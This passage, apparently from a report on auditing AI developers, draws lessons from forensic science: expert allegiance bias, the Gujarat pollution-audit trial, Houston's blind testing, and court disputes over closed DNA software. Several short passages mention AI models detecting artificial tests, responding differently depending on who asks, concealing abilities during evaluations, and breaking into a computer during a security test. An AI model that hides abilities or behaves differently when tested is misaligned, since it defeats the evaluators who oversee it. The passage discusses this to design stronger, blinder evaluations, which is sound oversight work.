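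Not every expert leaned towards the client. The effect was also weaker on the Static-99R, which Palo Alto University's *What Should Forensic Psychologists Know About PCL-R Training for Field Reliability Challenges* attributes to the instrument's more structured questions. This suggests that an employer's influence depends on how much discretion the checker has.

A more recent German experiment found a weaker effect. In *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, Otzipka and Volbert (2026) asked 159 psychologists and psychology students to assess a child's allegation of sexual abuse from a summary of the case. They told each participant that the client was the defence, the alleged victim's lawyer, or the court. Final ratings of the allegation didn't differ significantly by client, but participants working for the defence put more weight on evidence against the child's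 account than those working for the alleged victim's lawyer.

Half of the participants also had to list the competing explanations in a table and compare each piece of evidence against all of them. This made no significant difference to their ratings or to which evidence they stressed. A template like this may therefore not be enough for an AI company that worries about bias among its testers.

The German study deserves less weight than the American one. More than half of the participants were students, only ten were certified specialists in legal psychology, and a voucher for €5 or €7 is a weak reason to please a client. The researchers also recruited fewer than the 206 participants they had planned, so they could have missed a modest difference in the ratings. Still, the two studies together suggest that allegiance is a tendency, and that it can shape an expert's reasons even when it does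 not change the conclusion.

### Analysts who knew about the case

DNA analysis can depend on an analyst's judgement, even though forensic scientists often regard it as their most objective method. A sample from a sexual assault may contain DNA from several people, all of which appears as peaks on a single chart. An analyst must decide which peaks come from the same person and which are noise.

*Subjectivity and bias in forensic DNA mixture interpretation* (Dror and Hampikian, 2011) used such a chart from a gang rape case in the US state of Georgia. One of the attackers had named other men in return for a lighter sentence, and the law required corroboration before a court could hear that testimony. The original analysts knew about the case and reported that they couldn't exclude one of the named men as a source of the DNA, and that finding supplied the corroboration.

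Dror and Hampikian gave the same charts to 17 analysts at an accredited government laboratory. These analysts had nearly nine years' experience on average, and received the technical details that the original analysts had used but not the story of the case. Only one agreed that the man could not be excluded. Four called the evidence inconclusive and 12 excluded him.

The experiment suggests, but can't establish, that the story swayed the original analysts. Nobody assigned analysts at random to hear the story or not, and the original analysts may have differed from the 17 in other ways. The researchers also chose the case, which might be unusual. A better test would have given the story to half of the 17.

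The finding that the 17 disagreed with one another is more secure, because they worked in the same laboratory, followed the same guidelines and had identical data. Dror and Hampikian also cite work at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which sent the same DNA mixture data to many laboratories. The laboratories' estimates of the chance that a random person would fit the mixture ranged from about 1 in 430,000 to about 1 in 1.2 quadrillion. Changing the analysts' employer wouldn't have removed differences that large.

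### Auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on auditors comes from a trial involving factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996 the state has required its more polluting plants to undergo a yearly audit, and most plants in the category the trial studied hired a private firm to do it. The auditor visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the plant's air and water, and reports to the state's pollution control board.

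On paper, the system had strong safeguards. The board recertified audit teams every two years and could strike off a firm that filed false reports. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while proper sampling at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors evidently weren't taking all the samples.

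Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the board to test a different system over two years. Their sample had 473 plants. A random half stayed under the old rules, and for the rest the researchers made four changes:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid auditors from a central fund, at a flat rate of 45,000 rupees in the first year.
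- Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat readings. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

Near the end of the trial, the colleges also took repeat readings at plants under the old system, which the auditors there didn't expect. Those auditors had reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for dust from boiler chimneys, but the colleges found that 59% did. Suspiciously many of the auditors' readings were also just below the limit, between 75% and 100% of it, as the table shows.

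| | Auditors' dust readings just below the limit | Repeat readings just below the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | 73% | 19% |
| New system | 39% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system reported compliance 29 percentage points more often than the repeat readings justified. The new system cut that gap by 23 points, or about 80%.

The difference can't be explained only by better firms volunteering for the new system, because some firms worked under both systems at the same time, nine in the first year and 15 in the second. The same firm, whose staff already knew how to measure pollution, was 18 percentage points less likely to report that a pollutant met the limit when it worked under the new rules.

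Plants under the new system also cut their pollution. Six months after the last audits, it averaged 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the other plants. The dirtiest plants accounted for most of the fall, probably because the board reserved its harshest penalties for them. In the year before the trial, the board had cut off water or electricity to about one plant in ten. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed.

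The researchers introduced the changes together, so the trial can't show how much each one contributed. They suspected that some would fail alone. A plant that can still choose its auditor will look for a lenient one even if a central fund pays the fee, and an auditor with a guaranteed fee may take the money and invent the readings unless someone checks them.

However, auditors under the new system reported higher pollution from the start, before the researchers had announced any reward for accuracy. When the bonuses began, reported pollution rose by a further 0.26 standard deviations relative to the old system, after allowing for the downward trend. Under the old system, firms that had recently had a surprise visit also became more accurate, which suggests that the visits had an effect of their own. This evidence is weaker than the main result because nobody randomised the timing of the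 bonuses.

Gujarat made random assignment of auditors compulsory across the state in 2015. According to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, software now picks the auditor, so neither the auditors nor the regulator's officials have a say, and plants pay a fixed fee. J-PAL, the research network that the trial's economists belong to, gives no figures on whether auditors have remained accurate since.

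### Houston's blind tests

Houston's police closed their laboratory's DNA unit in 2002 after an outside audit found serious faults. New tests helped free Josiah Sutton, who had spent more than four years in prison for a rape he didn't commit. In 2014 the city handed its forensic work to the Houston Forensic Science Center, a public corporation with its own board. The mayor appoints the board's members and the city council confirms them, while the police remain the center's main customer.

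The new laboratory began testing its analysts without telling them. Ordinary accreditation requires regular proficiency tests, but analysts know when they are taking one. The Houston Forensic Science Center (2016) pointed this out when it extended its blind tests to DNA and fingerprints. For a blind test, quality staff make up a case to which they know the answer and send it in with the real ones. The test covers the whole process, from receiving the evidence to issuing the report.

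The laboratory started blind testing with blood alcohol in September 2015 and added drugs and firearms in December. It also introduced blind verification for firearms, in which a second examiner looks at the evidence without knowing the first examiner's conclusion (Houston Forensic Science Center (2015)). *Solving Daubert's Dilemma for the Forensic Sciences Through Blind Testing*, a law review article on the programme, describes tests in six disciplines and argues that they can give courts the error rates that forensic science has lacked.

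Between 2015 and 2018 the laboratory submitted 973 blind samples and completed work on 901 of them. Analysts recognised only 51 as tests, so the tests mostly measured how analysts worked when they thought the case was real.

*Blind testing in firearms* (Neuman, Hundl and colleagues, 2022) reports on 51 made-up cases in which examiners drew 570 conclusions about whether bullets or cartridge cases came from the same weapon. None of the conclusions was a false match or a false exclusion, but examiners answered "inconclusive" in 40.3% of the comparisons that had a definite right answer.

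A score of no errors doesn't mean an error rate of zero. If each conclusion is an independent trial with error rate *p*, the chance of seeing no errors in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 5% gives an approximate upper limit of

*p* ≈ 3 / *n*

or about 0.5% for 570 conclusions. But conclusions within one case aren't independent, because the same examiner looks at related pieces of evidence. If the 51 cases are the real trials, the upper limit is nearly 6% per case. The high share of inconclusive answers also leaves fewer chances to be wrong, and an examiner who is unsure can avoid a mark against their name by declining to answer.

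These figures are still useful, because a defence lawyer can see how the laboratory performed and what it left undecided. Houston could produce them only because somebody knew the right answers and the examiners didn't know they were being tested.

### Washington's independent laboratory

Washington DC set up its Department of Forensic Sciences in 2012 as a city agency separate from the police. It was much closer to what the 2009 committee wanted than most American laboratories were. In 2015 the laboratory had to stop DNA testing for most of a year after auditors faulted how it interpreted DNA mixtures.

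The larger failure involved the laboratory's firearms examiners, who had linked cartridge cases from two killings in 2015 to a single gun. Outside experts hired by prosecutors disagreed. According to a review the prosecutors commissioned, some of the laboratory's own examiners also changed their minds when they looked again, but managers reported the result as inconclusive. The ANSI National Accreditation Board found evidence that the laboratory had deliberately concealed information from assessors. The board suspended the laboratory's accreditation in April 2021 and withdrew it the following month.

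The loss of accreditation affected every discipline, and the city had to send work to outside laboratories. The department regained accreditation for DNA and chemistry, but not for firearms, around the end of 2023.

The managers seem to have wanted to protect the laboratory's reputation. Loyalty to the police does not easily explain their conduct, since it was prosecutors who challenged the result. An AI auditor will be tempted to protect its own reputation in the same way whenever someone finds a fault it missed, even if it has never taken money from the developer.

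Washington's experience does support giving other people access to the evidence. Outside experts could examine the original cartridge cases and reach their own conclusion. If they had seen only the laboratory's report, they would have had much less reason to doubt it.

### What independence can and can't fix

Changing whom a checker works for removes one reason to skew a result. Murrie and colleagues provide the cleanest evidence that this reason matters, because they gave experts the same files and training and varied only which side the experts believed they were working for. The finding is a good argument against letting prosecutors run laboratories whose work involves a lot of judgement. It's a weaker argument for any particular legal structure, since an independent laboratory that gets most of its work from the police may still want to please them.

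Auditors in Gujarat worked for separate companies from the plants they audited, but this did little to make them independent because the plants chose and paid them. The trial ended that dependence by assigning auditors at random and paying them from a central fund, and surprise visits made it riskier for them to make up results. The trial is strong evidence that these measures work in combination, but only suggestive evidence about the effect of each one.

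Blinding addresses a problem that remains after all of these changes. An analyst who knows that a suspect's accomplice has confessed may see a match in a confusing chart, whoever employs the analyst. A police laboratory could address this immediately by keeping the confession out of the analyst's file. Neither this nor blind proficiency testing requires a new employer.

Houston's tests don't show that independence made its examiners more accurate. The city changed the management, the governance and the testing, and nobody ran the same blind tests in the old laboratory. Independence may have helped by giving the laboratory a board willing to pay for tests and publish the results. A police chief might have done the same, but would have had more to lose from embarrassing errors in old convictions.

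Washington's laboratory was independent, but it did not handle a disputed result honestly. Moving a laboratory out of the police is therefore not enough to ensure honesty. This doesn't prove that police laboratories are just as good, since they have had many scandals of their own.

### How far this carries to AI companies

A finished watermark detector leaves its operator little room for bias, because with the same key and settings it gives a text the same score whoever runs it. People use judgement when they set the threshold, choose the texts for measuring error rates, and decide which rates to publish. A company that picked easy texts, perhaps without noticing, would be using its discretion much as Murrie's experts did. An outside body would therefore add more by measuring the detector's errors than by running it for each editor.

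Broad claims about AI behaviour are more like the psychopathy checklist. Suppose a model breaks into somebody else's computer during a security test. An evaluator reading the transcript must decide whether the model misunderstood its instructions or ignored them, and how much to infer from the incident about the model in general. An evaluator employed by the developer will often know the launch date and what managers hope to hear. Allegiance and context seem to have the most influence under these conditions.

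However, company staff know more about their models than outsiders do. Murrie's experts all had the same files, and Gujarat's auditors took the same kinds of readings under both systems, so neither experiment shows whether an insider's better information can make up for bias. Someone who has trained a model may spot a serious fault that an outsider would miss. This is the best reason to doubt that the forensic evidence settles the case for outside checkers, and also a reason to give those checkers the insiders' information.

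Developers could adopt some of the reforms without giving up their tools. A company could mix transcripts from its new model with transcripts from older and competing models, remove the models' names, and have evaluators score them all. Some evaluators would recognise a model from its style, but they would at least have to guess. A second evaluator could score a sample without seeing the first one's marks, as Houston's firearms examiners do.

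Blind tests of the model itself are harder. Houston's analysts spotted only about one in 18 blind tests, but an AI model may detect that a task looks artificial or, as in Transluce's tests, respond differently depending on who seems to be asking. A realistic test may therefore need to hide its purpose from both the model and the people scoring it.

Random assignment of auditors is more practical. The six companies that promised to hire auditors by 31 December are choosing their own, just as Gujarat's plants used to. If the government published a list of qualified firms, a lottery could assign them to companies, with exceptions for conflicts of interest. The companies could pay into a common fund at a fixed rate. With only a few qualified auditors, though, a company would soon learn how each one works, and might get the same one again in a year or two.

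Spot checks of AI audits would cost more than they did in Gujarat. If the most basic AI audit costs an estimated $300,000–600,000, repeating a fifth of the work would add roughly $60,000–120,000, which a leading developer could afford. The Gujarat prices also suggest that an auditor who charges less than the necessary tests cost probably hasn't done them.

AI companies probably would not respond as the plants did, because Gujarat's board could shut off a factory's electricity, while the American commitments are voluntary. Better audits would still inform customers and governments, but they would change a reluctant developer's behaviour only if somebody acted on them.

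Repeat measurements also work best when the thing being measured is definite. An engineering college can take a second reading from the same chimney, but no instrument can measure the risk that a model is misaligned, so two auditors may disagree about that risk even if both were careful. Finding out which auditor is more accurate requires testing them on models whose faults the tester already knows.

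### An experiment on AI evaluators

Researchers could combine Murrie's method with planted faults. They would train a set of models, give some a known fault, such as concealing an ability during tests, and leave others alone. Each evaluator would examine four models with the same tools and time limit, then say which had faults and how serious they were. The organisers would randomly vary three things:

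- whether the model's developer or a common fund hired the evaluator
- whether the evaluator heard the developer's own conclusion before starting
- whether the evaluator knew that another team might repeat the work

The three choices produce eight groups. With 16 evaluators in each, the experiment would need 128 people, and each comparison would set 64 against 64. The usual formula for the number needed on each side is

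*n* ≈ 2(1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*²

for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations at the 5% significance level. For *d* = 0.5 it gives 63, so 64 on each side would be enough to find an effect somewhat smaller than the largest one that Murrie and colleagues saw. It would not be enough to rule out a small one.

Recruitment would be the main obstacle. The experiment would need a large share of the world's outside evaluators, and because many of them know each other, they might soon discover that they had been misled about the client. It would be better to have real developers pay half of the evaluators and a real fund pay the rest. The organisers could also invite developers' own evaluators to examine the same models with the internal information they normally use. This comparison would be less rigorous, because the organisers could not randomly assign people to jobs at a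 developer such as Anthropic, but it would show whether insiders find more planted faults than outside evaluators do, despite working for the developer.

A study of text detectors would be much cheaper. Several newspapers and universities with approved access could mix texts of known origin into their ordinary submissions, so that the company couldn't tell which were tests. If the company reports a false positive rate of 1%, 10,000 human-written texts should produce 100 false flags, give or take 20. A count of 150 would be strong evidence that the published rate was too low for the kinds of text those users submit. The company could keep its key, but its terms of access would have to let the users publish what they found.

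## Can a closed tool be trusted if it has been tested? Evidence from the courts

Tests on texts of known origin can show how often a detector errs, but critics of closed tools often also want outsiders to read the source code, the instructions programmers write for a computer. American courts have dealt with this demand for nearly twenty years, mostly in cases about breath testers and DNA software.

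The record favours both testing a tool and having experts inspect its code. Testing and everyday use exposed all 14 errors that the makers of one leading DNA program had acknowledged by 2021, while outside experts inspected its code three times and found none of them. But experts who read the code of a breath tester and of another DNA program found faults that earlier tests had missed.

### How the software weighs a DNA mixture

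To interpret a DNA mixture, laboratories examine a standard set of places on the genome, called loci, where each person has two variants, or alleles, one from each parent. In a mixture the alleles overlap, some fail to show up (drop-out), and stray ones appear (drop-in). Probabilistic genotyping software models all this and reports a likelihood ratio:

LR = P(data, if the suspect contributed) / P(data, if an unrelated person contributed instead)

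The simplest case is a clean sample from one person. If the suspect has the same pair of alleles as the sample at one locus, and 1 person in 20 has that pair, the ratio is 1 ÷ (1/20) = 20. Ratios from independent loci multiply, so ten such loci give 20¹⁰, or about 10 trillion.

With a poor sample, the program also has to put numbers on things that nobody can observe. Suppose only allele 12 shows up at a locus, and the suspect has alleles 12 and 15. If the suspect was the source, allele 15 must have dropped out. Let *d* be the chance that an allele drops out, and suppose allele 12 makes up a tenth of all alleles in the population. Then about 1% of people have two copies of it and 18% have one, and the ratio is roughly

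*d*(1 − *d*) / (0.01 + 0.18 × *d*(1 − *d*))

This comes to 3.4 at a drop-out rate of 10%, which counts against the suspect, but 0.84 at a rate of 1%, which counts slightly in the suspect's favour. A real program makes many such estimates at every locus and multiplies the results, so a small mistake in the code can greatly change the final figure.

### The breath tester in *Chun*

In the mid-2000s New Jersey was replacing its old breathalysers with the Alcotest 7110, made by Draeger. Twenty drivers charged with drink-driving challenged the machine and asked to see its source code. The state's Supreme Court appointed a retired judge, who heard four months of testimony and found the machine reliable. Draeger then joined the case. The court's order in *State v. Chun* (2007) sent the matter back and let the drivers commission an analysis at their own expense.

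Two outside firms examined the code and found a buffer overflow, which happens when a program writes more data than the space set aside for it can hold. The overflow could make the Alcotest report the wrong result when a driver gave a third breath sample, which was required only if the first two readings were too far apart. The machine was also running without its check for catastrophic errors.

In March 2008, the New Jersey Supreme Court admitted results from the Alcotest, a breath-testing machine, on certain conditions (*State v. Jane H. Chun, et al*, 2008). The machine had printed the underlying measurements correctly, so the court ordered prosecutors to recalculate every three-breath result with a corrective formula. Future versions of the software had to print their version number on each report, and the state had to tell the public about any changes. The court dismissed the drivers'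 other complaints about the code as matters of style or theory, and said an "exhaustive review" had turned up few actual errors.

Both sides can use this case. The overflow was a real fault that four months of expert testimony had not revealed, but it affected only one uncommon situation, and the machine stayed in use.

The state could not easily have found the fault itself. According to the Forensic Research Group's *The Untestable Drunk Driving Test*, the state's contract with Draeger barred it from reverse-engineering the device. Universities that buy access to an AI detector should check for a similar clause.

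### New York's Forensic Statistical Tool

New York City's medical examiner developed a genotyping program, the Forensic Statistical Tool (FST), and used it in thousands of criminal cases. In *United States v. Johnson*, the defence subpoenaed the source code. The medical examiner's office tried to block the subpoena, but a federal judge ordered access in 2016, according to The Markup's *Powerful DNA Software Used in Hundreds of Criminal Cases Faces New Scrutiny* (2021).

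Nathaniel Adams, a systems engineer who reviewed the program for the defence, found that it did not follow the method its makers had described. If certain frequencies at a locus added up to more than 0.97, FST left that locus out of the calculation without notifying the user. This step appeared in neither the published papers nor the validation materials.

Because the ratios multiply, leaving out a locus can greatly raise or lower the final figure. Dropping a locus with a ratio of 0.1, which favours the suspect, multiplies the figure by ten, while dropping one with a ratio of 20 divides it by 20. Two software-testing experts, Mats Heimdahl and Jeanna Matthews, later told a New Jersey court that the hidden step tended to overstate the likelihood of guilt.

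A protective order, which limits who may see evidence and what they may do with it, at first kept the code from the public. The judge lifted the order after the news organisation ProPublica asked for the code's release. The medical examiner's office phased out FST.

This is the best evidence for reading code. FST had been through several validation studies, and there are signs that its programmers added the hidden step after one of them. If so, that study tested a different program from the one the city used in court. A tester who had only the program's outputs would have had no particular reason to suspect the hidden step.

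### *Pickett*, and what happened next

TrueAllele, made by Cybergenetics of Pittsburgh, is one of the main commercial programs. After a fatal shooting in Jersey City in 2017, police recovered a revolver and a ski mask along the route Corey Pickett had taken as he fled. The state laboratory couldn't interpret some of the DNA, so prosecutors sent the data to Cybergenetics. TrueAllele linked Pickett to both items but did not link his co-defendant to anything.

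Pickett's lawyers asked for the source code, records of bugs and changes, and the means to run the program. Mark Perlin, a co-founder of Cybergenetics, replied that TrueAllele had about 170,000 lines of dense mathematical code, which would take eight and a half years to read at ten lines an hour.

Most of the argument was about the terms of access, which prosecutors did not refuse outright. Cybergenetics initially offered to let an expert read the code on a company computer, under video surveillance, and take notes by hand. Any breach would make the expert liable for $1 million. The company later dropped some conditions but kept the liability and the requirement to take notes by hand. The trial judge sided with the prosecution in June 2020.

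In *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021), the New Jersey Appellate Division reversed that decision. It held that a defendant who shows a specific need for the code of novel genotyping software can see it under a protective order. The trial judge should consider whether the request has a rational basis, how precisely the defence has described what it wants, how the court can protect the company's secrets, and anything unusual about the case. "Hiding the source code is not the answer," the judges wrote. They also used Perlin's estimate against the company, reasoning that if reviewing the code by eye would take more than eight years, that is a good reason to let experts use software.

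Cybergenetics' list of court rulings, *TrueAllele Source Code*, shows that the trial court in *Pickett* issued a protective order on 1 March 2021 and that the state sought leave to appeal three weeks later. The list has no later entry for the case and no findings from a review. *Pickett* is an important ruling about access, but it provides no evidence about whether TrueAllele's code has serious faults.

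### Two computers in *Ellis*

Experts saw TrueAllele's code in *United States v. Ellis*, a federal case in Pennsylvania. The Markup reported that the defence was at first offered a read-only iPad and later won the right to a copy that its experts could run. In *Litigating DNA Software Panel*, Matthews (2022) describes what she and her colleagues received.

One computer had a working copy of TrueAllele, but the experts could not see how it worked. The other had the source code, with some files missing and the rest taken out of their folders and mixed together. It also had the wrong operating system and no instructions for building the program. The experts could not build a working copy from the code, so they could not follow Ellis's data through the calculation. They also could not confirm that this code had produced the program on the first computer.

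The court's order had covered nearly everything they needed, including the third-party software that TrueAllele depends on. Ellis pleaded guilty, and no court ruled on what a proper review would have found.

### *Anderson* and the case for admitting a closed program

Pennsylvania police found a gun in a bag that also held Hunter Anderson's ID. Their laboratory couldn't say whether Anderson's DNA was on the gun, but TrueAllele calculated a likelihood ratio of 11.5 trillion. Anderson asked the court to exclude that evidence and argued that the defence should have had the source code. The trial judge refused. Anderson pleaded guilty, keeping the right to appeal that ruling, and received 78 months in prison.

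The Third Circuit, a federal appeal court, upheld the decision in March 2026 (*United States of America v. Hunter Ryan Anderson*, 2026). Under the federal test, known as *Daubert*, a judge considers whether a method is testable, how often it errs, whether standards govern it, whether it has been peer reviewed and whether the relevant scientists accept it. The court thought TrueAllele did well on all five.

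Prosecutors had also given the defence TrueAllele's algorithm, a log of changes to the code, and the chance to use a computer running the program with about 27,000 DNA profiles from a university. Cybergenetics had run Anderson's data through five unrelated programs and got similar ratios. The court described source code as merely the text that implements the algorithm, and declined to authorise a "fishing expedition" through it.

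One of the experts from *Ellis* had testified for Anderson. The judges noted that this expert identified no specific fault from the earlier review, and that Anderson hadn't asked for relief from the *Ellis* protective order to present one. That is a fair point against the defence, but an expert who couldn't build the program had little chance of finding a fault that affected its results.

*Anderson* and *Pickett* conflict less than they seem to. At the time, New Jersey courts asked whether scientists generally accepted the method, and the judges in *Pickett* counted computer scientists among them. The Third Circuit counted only people who work in forensic DNA. It was also deciding whether the evidence was good enough to put before a jury, leaving its flaws to cross-examination. Anderson pleaded guilty, so that cross-examination never took place. New Jersey has since adopted a test closer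 to *Daubert* for criminal cases, so it is unclear how far other courts there will follow *Pickett*.

Most courts have agreed with the Third Circuit. The judges in *Pickett* counted 18 courts that had refused access to TrueAllele's code. Cybergenetics' *Appellate Decisions* (2026) reports that trial judges have admitted the program's results more than fifty times after a challenge, and that all nine appeal courts to consider its reliability have upheld it. However, the *Pickett* judges called earlier rulings a "house of cards", because many relied on one 2012 decision, which relied on Perlin's evidence.

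### The vendor's case for testing

Companies such as Cybergenetics argue that a jury needs to know how often the program is wrong, and that the way to find out is to run it on DNA mixtures whose contributors are known. Reading the code can't produce an error rate. A Cybergenetics court declaration cites more than forty validation studies of TrueAllele, none of which needed the source code. In one, which Perlin carried out with Virginia's state laboratory, the false positive rate was 0.005%. Perlin put the rate for human analysts at 2% to 6%.

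Official guidance also supports testing. The guidelines for validating genotyping software from a scientific working group associated with the FBI call for tests and do not require anyone to read the code. And a company that shows its code to outsiders risks losing it to one of at least ten groups that, according to Perlin, have built similar programs. (AI developers make a comparable argument about watermark keys.)

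The vendors' best evidence comes from STRmix, TrueAllele's main rival. Several briefs in *Pickett* said that reviewers had found serious errors in STRmix's code. The judges repeated this early in their opinion but later accepted that testing had found the errors first. STRmix (2021) published a correction two weeks after the ruling. It had found 14 errors since releasing the software. Users or staff noticed three because a result looked odd, and found the other 11 by calculating intermediate results separately and comparing them with the program's. Independent experts had inspected the code three times while some of these errors were in it, and had found none that affected its performance.

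The briefs also said that one error produced wrong results in 60 cases in Queensland, Australia. STRmix replied that laboratory analysts had found the error, that it led to 24 amended statements, and that the changes were small and were made before any of the cases reached court. It also said that the ratio stayed the same in the murder case that attracted the most attention. The company has an obvious interest in the matter, but its account fits the newspaper report that the briefs cited.

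### The defence's case for reading the code

Defence experts reply that a validation study covers only the conditions it tests. STRmix's own figures show how easily a study can miss a rare fault. When its team searched more than 20,000 cases in South Australia and New Zealand for the Queensland error, they found 22 instances, or about 1 in 900. If a fault affects a share *r* of samples, the chance that a study of *n* samples includes at least one of them is

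1 − (1 − *r*)^*n*

For *r* = 0.0011, that is only about 10% in a study of 100 samples and 67% in a study of 1,000. Chun's buffer overflow and FST's hidden step were also faults that took effect only under particular conditions.

Even when a test sets off a fault, the tester may not notice. A breath tester's reading can be compared with a blood test, but nobody can look up the true likelihood ratio for a DNA mixture. If the program reports a ratio of 10 billion when a correct calculation would give 10 million, it has still pointed to the right person, so the result will count as a success in the study.

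A program's ratios can be partly tested. If they are right, no more than 1 in *x* people who did not contribute to the sample should get a ratio of *x* or higher. Any result with a ratio of at least *x* is at least *x* times less likely if an unrelated person contributed instead than if the person being compared did, and the probabilities of all such results if that person did contribute add up to no more than 1. A tester could compare a mixture with 100,000 non-contributors and expect at most about 100 of them to get a ratio above 1,000. If 500 did, the program would be overstating the strength of its evidence.

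But this check can't confirm the enormous ratios that juries hear. In *Anderson*, Perlin estimated that a ratio of that size would be wrong about once in 146 trillion times. Supporting that figure by testing alone would take about 440 trillion comparisons without an error. The figure must therefore depend largely on the program's model and on the assumption that the code implements it correctly. The court cited the figure as a reason to trust TrueAllele without seeing the code, which seems circular.

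The other objection is about who runs the tests. Perlin co-wrote seven of the eight peer-reviewed TrueAllele studies presented in *Anderson*. The Third Circuit thought this mattered little because independent scientists had reviewed the papers, but peer reviewers normally read a manuscript without running the program. A 2016 report by the US president's science advisers asked for studies by groups unconnected with the developers. In 2024, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology noted that there was too little public data for an outside assessment of such programs.

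Software also changes. Upturn, a group that works on technology and justice, told the New Jersey Appellate Division that the version of TrueAllele used on Pickett's data was newer than every validation study the prosecution had cited. An AI company that updates its detector every few months would have the same problem.

Courts can address some of these weaknesses without seeing the code. NACDL's *United States v. Tyler Scott Johnston* describes a New York case in which a federal judge excluded DNA evidence in 2025, partly because of gaps in what the laboratory could reliably handle. Six relatives had used the tested comforter, which made the DNA mixture unusually complex. The judge needed to know only what the laboratory had been able to validate, regardless of its accreditation.

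### What the STRmix errors show about both arguments

Of the 14 errors found in STRmix, 11 came to light when somebody recalculated intermediate results, although its developers present this record as evidence that testing works better than reading code. Someone who sees only the final ratio can't make this check, which requires knowing what the program should produce at each stage and seeing what it did produce.

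STRmix's own team found most of these errors, often while preparing a new version, and by then some of the affected software had already been in use. All 14 errors got through whatever checks the company made before release. This record is therefore good evidence that reading code is a poor way to find small numerical mistakes, but weaker evidence that outsiders can find them when the program is closed.

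Matthews asked for much the same thing in *Ellis*. She wanted to use a debugger, a standard tool that runs a program one step at a time, to follow the defendant's data through the calculation. This would combine the strengths of the two approaches. The expert could see which parts of the code a case used, check each intermediate result and spot any step that isn't in the published method, without reading all 170,000 lines.

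So the *Pickett* judges reached the better rule, although they overstated code review's role in finding STRmix's errors. The *Anderson* judges were right that tests should come first, but they were too quick to assume that code matches its published algorithm, since FST's code did not.

### Horizon

In the British Post Office's Horizon scandal, courts trusted a closed computer system. Horizon, which Fujitsu supplied, kept the accounts of post office branches from 1999. When it showed a shortfall, the Post Office held the subpostmaster who ran the branch responsible. The Post Office itself prosecuted hundreds of subpostmasters for offences such as theft and false accounting, based on Horizon's figures. Courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that involved Horizon data, including some brought by other prosecutors.

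English law presumed that a computer was working properly unless someone produced evidence that it wasn't. This was hard for the subpostmasters to do, because the Post Office and Fujitsu held the evidence. In 2019 the High Court found, in *Bates v Post Office*, that bugs in Horizon could and did create false shortfalls, and that Fujitsu's staff could change branch accounts remotely. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, and Parliament overturned hundreds more by law in 2024.

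An accounting system can be right nearly all the time and still ruin people. The Post Office had long defended Horizon as robust, and most branches' accounts did balance most of the time. But if a fault spoiled one monthly account in 10,000 across 12,000 branches, it would create about 14 false shortfalls a year, and investigators would look at exactly those accounts.

Much of the evidence that exposed Horizon came from Fujitsu's records of known errors, which the Post Office had resisted handing over. Someone disputing a closed tool's result may therefore learn more, and far sooner, from the maker's list of bugs than from the tool's code. *Pickett* covers such records, and the prosecution in *Anderson* did provide a log of changes.

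TrueAllele is less troubling than Horizon in one respect. The Post Office decided whom to prosecute and treated the shortfalls Horizon reported as debts owed to it. Cybergenetics, which makes TrueAllele, does neither. A university that built its own closed detector and disciplined students based on the results would be closer to the Post Office's position.

### Proposed Rule 707

American federal courts have no rule written for evidence that AI produces. When an expert relies on a program, as Perlin did, Rule 702 requires the expert's methods to be reliable. But the rule doesn't clearly apply when someone with no expertise presents the output. Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, gives the example of a police officer who testifies that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit (abstract reproduced in Solum 2026, *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem*). The same uncertainty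 might arise if a manager fired somebody over a watermark result and brought a printout to court.

The federal judiciary's evidence committee proposed Rule 707, which would have applied Rule 702's standards to "machine-generated" evidence offered without an expert. The proposal was open for public comment from August 2025 to February 2026. Many commenters thought the term "machine-generated" was too broad, and LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026) reports that the American Bar Association opposed the rule as redundant. Others, including the American Civil Liberties Union, said courts already needed a rule of this kind.

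In May 2026 the committee rewrote the proposal but did not put it forward. The new draft covers only artificial intelligence (Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, 2026). Anyone offering AI output would ordinarily need an expert to explain how the system produced it reliably, although a court could accept other proof in exceptional cases. They would also have to give the other side advance notice.

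The draft's explanatory note partly supports each side of the dispute over closed tools. Under the note, a judge should consider whether anyone has validated the system in conditions similar to the case, whether people independent of the developer have evaluated it, and whether they and the opposing party have access to it. If nobody can explain how the system reached its answer, the court should usually reject the evidence, but good validation studies could be enough to admit it. This seems a sensible approach to large AI models, whose workings even their developers can't fully explain.

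The committee planned to discuss the draft with technical experts in the autumn. The draft has not become law, and Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are "inching toward mothballing" their work on AI evidence. Even if adopted, Rule 707 would change little in cases like *Anderson*, because an expert testified there.

A separate draft rule on deepfakes could make access to detectors more important. A party who claimed that a recording was AI-generated would first have to produce enough evidence to support the claim. The other side would then have to show that the recording was more likely than not authentic. A watermark result would be an obvious way to meet the first requirement, but only for a party who could get the test done. The committee is holding this draft in reserve because few courts have had to deal with deepfakes so far.

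### Protective orders as a model for access

A protective order lets an outsider examine a secret without making it public. Civil courts regularly use such orders when software companies sue each other. The model order for patent cases in northern California lets experts print parts of the source code and doesn't impose automatic damages. Cybergenetics' demand for $1 million per breach was therefore unusual, and it would have deterred most of the people able to examine the code.

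*Ellis* shows that an order can look generous and still produce very little. A useful one would require the company to provide:

- a complete copy that the expert can build and run, with instructions
- proof that this copy matches the program that produced the disputed result
- the disputed data, and tools for following it through each step
- the company's records of bugs, changes and failed tests
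- a way for the expert to take digital notes and quote short pieces of code to the court

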